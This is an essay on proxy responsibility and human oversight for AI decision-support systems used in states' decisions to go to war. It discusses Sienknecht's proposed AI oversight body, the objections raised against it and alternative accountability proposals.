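The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but focusing on those errors can obscure how years of relying on automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

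Proxy responsibility could make scapegoating official policy, with a ministry choosing whom to blame before anything goes wrong. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on moral responsibility for civilian harm in human-AI military teams, describes further harms to the people in those teams. If the military pairs conscientious soldiers badly with AI, they may detach from their decisions or suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in something they believe to be wrong. The paper recommends that armed forces track these effects with methods from workplace health and safety, and closely examine any system that takes away human agency.

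*Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* acknowledges that an institutional response has risks and needs safeguards. The best reply on Sienknecht's behalf is that a state can avoid making the proxy a scapegoat. People usually pick a scapegoat after the event, because that person is close at hand and has little power. A state could instead choose a senior proxy in advance, let her refuse a system she distrusts, and limit her obligations when she was not at fault. It should also make clear that appointing her does not excuse anyone else.

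Naming no one is also dangerous. AIhub warns that after a failure, a machine's "autonomous behaviour" can become the final explanation, with no responsible person identified, even though humans chose the system's objectives and permissions. A proxy would have to say who chose them, which could lead investigators to people with more power than she has. This would not fully protect her, because newspapers and opposition politicians may ignore the difference between owing an explanation and deserving blame, and a government in trouble would have good reason to obscure it.

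### Should anyone want to close the gap?

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring see some value in responsibility gaps. They imagine a government that must choose between officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. The two are equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistake, so the same number of people wrongly go without money either way. But if officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for them. They may lose their jobs or feel guilty, and Mainz and colleagues think it is bad for them even if nobody ever finds out. To support this, they say that a parent whose daughter has been in a violent fight should hope she was defending herself rather than attacking, even if no one will ever know.

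Someone might object that automation also deprives officials of credit for good decisions. Mainz and colleagues answer that wrongdoing may matter more than doing right, and that even if they matter equally, the balance depends on how often people go wrong. Suppose a right decision counts as plus 10 for the official and a wrong one as minus 10. If she is right only four times in ten, each decision has an expected value of minus 2. With the AI system, the value is zero. They claim that sparing people responsibility for wrongdoing counts in favour of a responsibility gap, but they accept that other reasons may outweigh it.

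In a decision to go to war, other reasons usually outweigh the benefit of a responsibility gap. The benefit goes to the officials, while the people under attack are left with no one who owes them an answer. A leader who expects never to be a wrongdoer may also become less careful about starting wars. The philosopher John Danaher offers a related defence of gaps, arguing that machines can relieve people of the psychological burden of tragic choices. But Erskine and Miller report that Neil Renic, another member of their project, worries that decision-support systems keep leaders from developing a "tragic sensibility", which he thinks they need when they consider war. If he is right, the relief Danaher describes is a reason for concern.

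The argument also applies poorly to decision support, because the head of government still orders the strike and remains responsible for it. It applies better to automated self-defence, which removes someone from the decision. Even there, a proxy who is not at fault and owes only an explanation does not become a wrongdoer, so appointing her need not cause the main harm that Mainz and colleagues want to avoid.

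### Keeping control instead of appointing a substitute

Supporters of meaningful human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, want people to keep enough understanding of a machine and enough power over it to be responsible in the ordinary way. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in 2018. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant humans, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. The second condition overlaps with proxy responsibility, but it rules out a proxy who does not understand the system.

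This strategy may prevent a mistaken war, which a proxy who can only explain the war afterwards cannot do. It does not require perfect prediction. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that even self-learning weapons can be morally acceptable under restricted conditions despite their unpredictability.

When AI only advises, the head of government already has formal control, so she needs a realistic chance to doubt the advice. Contributors to Erskine's policy report suggest ways to provide one. Yee-Kuang Heng wants intelligence agencies to build a "challenge function" into their work and to practise questioning AI output before a crisis. Benjamin Zala, writing about nuclear weapons, would limit what states use AI-assisted warnings for. Ashley Deeks wants contracts to let the ministry see a system's training data and limitations.

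These measures have limits. Leins and Kaspersen, whom Erskine and Miller quote, doubt that any single human can "understand and oversee" complex AI systems. Control can also make a system less useful. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake, and it won the game. A leader who rejects every conclusion her analysts find strange will sometimes reject a correct warning, but accepting such conclusions will sometimes lead her to start a war over a false alarm.

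Human control and proxies therefore serve different purposes. Sienknecht's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons suggests that she wants both. A government that had time for a human check but appointed a proxy instead would be using the proxy as an excuse for skipping the check.

### Two versions of the troop-movement example

Suppose first that the defence minister is the proxy and can demand a second assessment or delay the recommendation by six hours. She knows that nobody has tested the system on military exercises, but when the alarm comes she says nothing, and the head of government orders the strike. The minister deserves some of the blame. She had control, since a delay would have revealed the exercise, and she knew enough to ask for one.

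Her agreement to be a proxy can help to put her at fault. Without it, she might reasonably have left the matter to the chief of staff. As the proxy, she had a duty to question the system, and she neglected it. The critic of the blank check would say that the agreement is redundant here because she was at fault anyway, but that overlooks how the role can contribute to the fault. A state cannot assign blame directly, but it can assign duties and blame the people who fail in them. If she had demanded the second assessment and it had also pointed to an attack, she would owe the families an explanation but would not deserve blame.

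Now suppose a new minister took office the day before the strike and inherited the role of proxy. The alarm allowed only ten minutes for a decision, and she heard about it after the missiles had been launched. She could not have stopped the attack or known about the flaw. A person can be responsible for a loss of control because of an earlier choice, as when a driver gets drunk before a crash, but the minister made no such choice. If she had been in office for a year without reviewing the system, her case would be closer to the driver's.

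She can still open the ministry's files to an inquiry, explain to the neighbouring state how the error happened, arrange compensation and take the system out of service. The head of government remains responsible for ordering the strike, and the inquiry may find that the previous minister approved the system carelessly. If it finds that everyone acted reasonably, someone will still owe the families an explanation, even though nobody is to blame.

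## The proposed AI oversight body and whether it would work

Proxy responsibility requires an organisation to choose the proxies and tell them what the AI system can and cannot do. Sienknecht proposes a new institution for this, which she calls an AI oversight body or, in some texts, an AI department. In her 2025 abstract, she argues that it "creates the preconditions necessary for attributing proxy responsibility to individuals", who would serve as the proxies instead of the body itself.

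### The design

Sienknecht describes the body in most detail in her brief for Erskine's policy report. It would advise those involved in a decision to go to war but would have no power to decide. Its members would be experts from civil society, law, ethics and technology, together with integrators, developers and decision-makers. She wants to integrate it "horizontally" into the military's organisation, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. This probably means it would work alongside existing branches instead of adding a level to the chain of command. She also describes it as a mechanism for democratic oversight that would give ethical guidance on the resort to force.

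These features are hard to combine. A body inside the military could easily learn about a system but would struggle to oversee the military on the public's behalf. Decision-makers who sat on it would receive advice they had helped to write, and a developer might have to judge her own company's product. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, two other members of the project, suggest states might set up an independent regulator to ensure that experts properly assess the risks of decision-support systems. They think the control of other hazardous technologies, such as nuclear power, could be a starting point. A regulator would have fewer conflicts of interest, though a ministry could more easily withhold information from it. In her brief, Sienknecht does not say who would appoint the body's members or whether they could publish their advice.

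In *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force*, Sienknecht also proposes to "compartmentalize" the decision process. Several institutions usually shape a decision to use force, so she calls the new department "an institutional response to an institutional problem". The abstract does not list the compartments, but in the troop-movement example they might be the intelligence assessment, the military recommendation, the legal review and the political decision. This division would show which stages use software and who works on them.

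Compartments are less useful for catching errors that arise between compartments. Assaad and Williams argue that AI makes decision support more complex partly because its components interact in ways that can mislead the people deciding. For example, an alarm threshold that is sensible for an analyst with a day to check may be dangerous if the chief of staff's plans allow only an hour, even though neither office made a mistake on its own. Someone would have to look at the whole process to notice the problem, which may be why Sienknecht wants the department to integrate the institutions as well as divide their work.

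### How advice could make someone answerable

Sienknecht's abstracts and brief do not explain how the body would create the preconditions for responsibility. A reconstruction might run as follows:

1. The body goes through the decision process compartment by compartment and records what the AI system contributes to each.
2. The state names an official to answer for each contribution, and the body advises on who has enough authority and knowledge.
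3. Developers and integrators use the body to tell that official about the system's weaknesses.
4. The official accepts, restricts or refuses the system, and the body keeps a record of her reasons.
5. In a crisis, the body reminds decision-makers of the known weaknesses, and afterwards it gives its records to any inquiry.

In the troop-movement example, suppose that a developer tells the body two years before the crisis that her company never tested the system on military exercises. The body advises the defence minister that nobody should act on an alarm until an analyst has checked for signs of an exercise. If the minister agrees, the analyst knows to spend her hour on that check and may find that the neighbour announced its manoeuvres a month earlier. If the minister refuses because the check would take time, she cannot claim after the strike that she did not know about the gap in testing,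 and an inquiry could ask whether her refusal was reasonable.

The body would give officials knowledge and control they would otherwise lack, turning part of the responsibility gap into ordinary responsibility. In a separate brief, Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht similarly call for required discussions between developers, integrators and users throughout a system's life. But the participants cannot warn each other about a weakness that nobody has discovered. If such a weakness caused an error, the minister would be a proxy in the strict sense, because she would owe the families an explanation for an error that was not her fault.

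Timing also limits the body. A committee with outside experts could hardly meet, read the evidence and agree on advice within the hour that the example allows, so it would have to do most of its useful work in peacetime.

In the conference abstract, Sienknecht remarks that a substitute falls short of the original. She then says she will discuss the risks of an institutional response and possible safeguards, but does not name any. Other members of her project have raised some of the likely objections, and the replies below are ones that a defender of the body could make.

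### Advisers who cannot stop a war

Filler argues that even a justified decision to harm leaves a "moral remainder", an idea he takes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. He wants the humans who decide on force to bear all of this burden, which they would not do if an adviser took over part of it. International criminal law similarly limits the crime of aggression to people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action, which would exclude most advisers.

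The natural reply is that advisers are responsible for their advice and leaders for the war. In January 2003 Michael Wood, the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, warned the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that invading Iraq without a further UN resolution would be unlawful. Straw wrote back that he noted the advice but did not accept it. Wood did not become responsible for the invasion. Because the letters survived, the later public inquiry could question both men about them.

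A veto over war would give the body more control, but it would also take the decision away from elected leaders, which fits poorly with democratic oversight. A veto over software is more plausible. If the members could block a poorly tested system, it would be fair to hold them responsible for letting it in. Sienknecht does not propose such a veto. As long as the body only advises, the proxies should be ministers and officers with authority over the system, and the body's members should answer only for their advice.

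### More people in the process

A committee may also be a poor remedy for the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI is either that problem or the question of whether groups can be responsible. If it is the problem of many hands, the body would add seven kinds of member to a process that already involves too many people, on top of the network of proxies Sienknecht proposes.

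As with the proxies, the number of people matters less if the state records what each person did. The philosopher Miguel Garcia-Godinez also writes about "proxy responsibility", but in cases of proxy agency, such as when a jury delivers its verdict through a foreperson. He examines what makes the principals and the proxy responsible for their own contributions to the joint act. An oversight body could work similarly, with a chair who presents its advice and a record of how each member voted. The comparison does not apply to the AI system, which contributes to the result without sharing an intention with anyone.

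One could also hold the body responsible as a group if it met Erskine's test for moral agency in organisations. But Sienknecht wants to hold individuals responsible, with good reason, because a government can dissolve a committee that embarrasses it.

### Cover for a decision already made

A leader who has already chosen war might consult the body just so she can say she did. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, describe a similar problem in AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They argue that human oversight formally meets the requirement to keep a human in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability undermine it. Their evidence concerns the conduct of war, but the political pressure is likely to be at least as strong when a head of government has staked her career on starting one.

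The British debate before the Iraq war shows how governments can use expert advice selectively. On 7 March 2003 the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, gave the prime minister a long opinion that set out serious doubts about whether an invasion would be legal without another UN resolution. Ten days later he told Parliament in a short written answer that it would be lawful, without mentioning these doubts. The government didn't publish the full opinion until 2005. A minister could treat an AI oversight body the same way, announcing that it had reviewed the system but keeping its reservations secret.

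It would help if the body reviewed a system before there was any particular war to justify, and if members who disagreed had a right to send their dissent to a parliamentary committee cleared to read secret material. Bianca Baggiarini, who also took part in the project, argues that technological transparency should not come at the cost of social and political transparency. Citizens who knew a model's error rate would still know little about why their government wanted a war. Even with both safeguards, a government that controlled appointments could choose members who rarely dissented.

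### Delay and deterrence

Osonde Osoba, another member of the project, objects that inefficient procedures for governing AI could weaken military deterrence, which works partly because an adversary expects a timely response. If the procedures slowed a state's decisions, an adversary might gamble on seizing territory before the state had finished its review.

Osoba presents this as a hypothetical scenario, and he still recommends governance programmes as long as they balance accountability against efficiency. If the body did most of its work in peacetime, it would add little delay in a crisis. It might save time, because leaders would already know which of the system's alarms to distrust. Where a machine fires within seconds, no committee could review the shot, so the body could influence only whether and under what conditions the state used the system.

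Speed also carries risks. Neil Renic warns that a decision process with no slack fails easily when circumstances change, and he thinks some inefficiency is worth keeping. Ashley Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, which would make it especially dangerous to strike hastily on a computer's advice. In the troop-movement example, the neighbour was not planning an attack, so the fast response had nothing to deter and started the war.

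How long a state can safely delay depends on whether its forces would survive a first strike. Benjamin Zala notes that AI could increase a state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive. A state with that confidence can wait for a second assessment, but Osoba's objection is serious for a state that expects to lose its air force on the ground, because it has much less time.

### A body that defers to the machine

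Erskine and Davis are concerned that a whole institution, and not only its staff, may come to defer to computers. They call this institutional automation bias. A ministry might, for example, shorten the time for checking predictions because the predictions are usually right. Staff then come to see the checks as redundant, and eventually the procedure leaves no time for checking. Even a new analyst with a healthy distrust of computers would then be unable to check the predictions.

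This is one of four changes that Erskine and Davis expect as states embed AI in their decisions. AI would also disrupt chains of command and hide steps in the decision process. And because machine-learning models use old data to analyse new situations, AI would tie future plans to the past. Together these changes would weaken what Erskine and Davis call institutional learning, a state's ability to examine its own conduct and reform itself. They fear that states would then respond less to foreign criticism and to international norms against going to war.

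An oversight body could partly help by mapping the decision process and then re-establishing the lines of accountability that AI had broken. But it would be part of the same institution and could fall into the same habits. After approving thirty systems without an incident, it might barely read the file on the next one, or use an AI system to summarise it.

The body's approval could even make other people less careful. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, ran a survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, varying the features of the AI systems they judged. He found that the officers generally trusted AI, and that their trust depended partly on human and regulatory oversight. He measured attitudes, not whether officers checked a system's output, but an analyst who knows that experts have approved the system may see less need to question an alarm.

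The best defence is to make disagreement with the machine routine. Osoba recommends regular red-team exercises, in which people look for a system's weaknesses. Renic suggests using virtual reality to test how much time pressure leaders can bear before they stop thinking ethically or lose the ability to override the system. The oversight body could run such exercises and publish how often officials rejected a false alarm. If officials never rejected one, the body would have reason to worry about its own reviews too.

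### Other proposals from the project

Jenny Davis proposes a model of "experts-in-the-loop", in which senior officers and intelligence specialists would be core decision-makers, with enough technical training to understand what an AI system contributes. She thinks people with mainly technical skills could not adequately replace them, because someone has to interpret the information and weigh the consequences. She would also prohibit automating decisions to go to war, which is broader than Sienknecht's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

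Davis's experts would have more control than Sienknecht's advisers, and in the troop-movement example a specialist on the neighbour's army might have recognised that the movement was an exercise. But Davis's proposal leaves open who would be responsible if the expert were also deceived. The two ideas are compatible, since an expert with a vote would make a better proxy than an adviser without one.

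Yee-Kuang Heng concentrates on training. He wants analysts to develop "futures literacy", the ability to think through several possible futures instead of fixing on one prediction, and he wants governments to change analysts' work settings to help them resist groupthink. These measures could reach many more people than a central committee could. An analyst who routinely asked what else the troop movements could mean might prevent the war without the oversight body intervening. However, training does little for accountability, and a good analyst can still run out of time.

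Osoba proposes a minimal governance standard for military organisations that combine humans and AI. He argues that even a sparse set of rules can encourage a culture of accountability, and that technical explanations of opaque systems will not solve the accountability problem. His standard could be cheaper than a new institution because existing offices could apply it. Someone would also have to enforce it, and Sienknecht's proposed oversight body could do so if it had more than an advisory role.

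Sarah Logan starts from what happens after an unjust war. As Erskine and Miller explain, democratic bureaucracies usually leave documents, such as minutes of meetings, that help investigators hold leaders to account. AI may replace part of this record with outputs that nobody can fully explain. Logan would borrow rules of evidence from international criminal law to make up for that loss.

Logan's approach would still be useful if a government had never created an oversight body or had filled it with loyal members. Investigators in the troop-movement example could use budgets, emails and witnesses to establish who knew about the system's weaknesses. The approach would not prevent the strike, though, and it would require a court or inquiry with the power to question those involved. Sienknecht's body would give Logan's investigators better evidence, and its members would have a reason to keep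 honest records if they knew they might be investigated.

### Reception by governments

The project presented its early recommendations to nine senior Australian officials at a one-day roundtable in Canberra in July 2024. Five came from the Department of Defence, two from Foreign Affairs and Trade, one from Home Affairs, and one from Industry, Science and Resources. They included Adam McCarthy, the chief counsel at Foreign Affairs and Trade, and Air Commodore Jarrod Pendlebury, who worked on strategic policy at Defence. The officials commented on the briefs, but only the authors are responsible for the final text.

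The recommendations also reached the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The project sent a submission, which the UN's disarmament library holds under the Australian National University's name. Erskine and Miller report that the Secretary-General's June 2025 report summarizes the project's recommendations.

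Sienknecht's oversight body comes from one of the 19 briefs in the policy report. The officials' comments and a UN summary of submissions concern the project as a whole, and neither commits any government to creating the body.

Governments' own rules mostly cover matters other than AI-assisted decisions to go to war. As of July 2025, there were no legally binding international rules specifically on military AI (SIPRI 2025). The Cove compares US, British and NATO standards for human judgement over military AI, mainly for weapons and targeting. NATO's principles come closest to Sienknecht's aim because they require that "clear human responsibility shall apply", but this wording does not specify who is responsible.

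Some Australian intelligence agencies already have a partial counterpart to the oversight body Sienknecht proposes. Logan cites a report by the country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, which found many agencies proactive in setting up AI governance boards. Logan welcomes the agencies' attention to ethics and bias but wants them to also discuss accuracy, including the limits of models trained mainly on English-language text. A government interested in Sienknecht's proposal could begin by asking such a board to name an official accountable for each AI system that informs advice on war.
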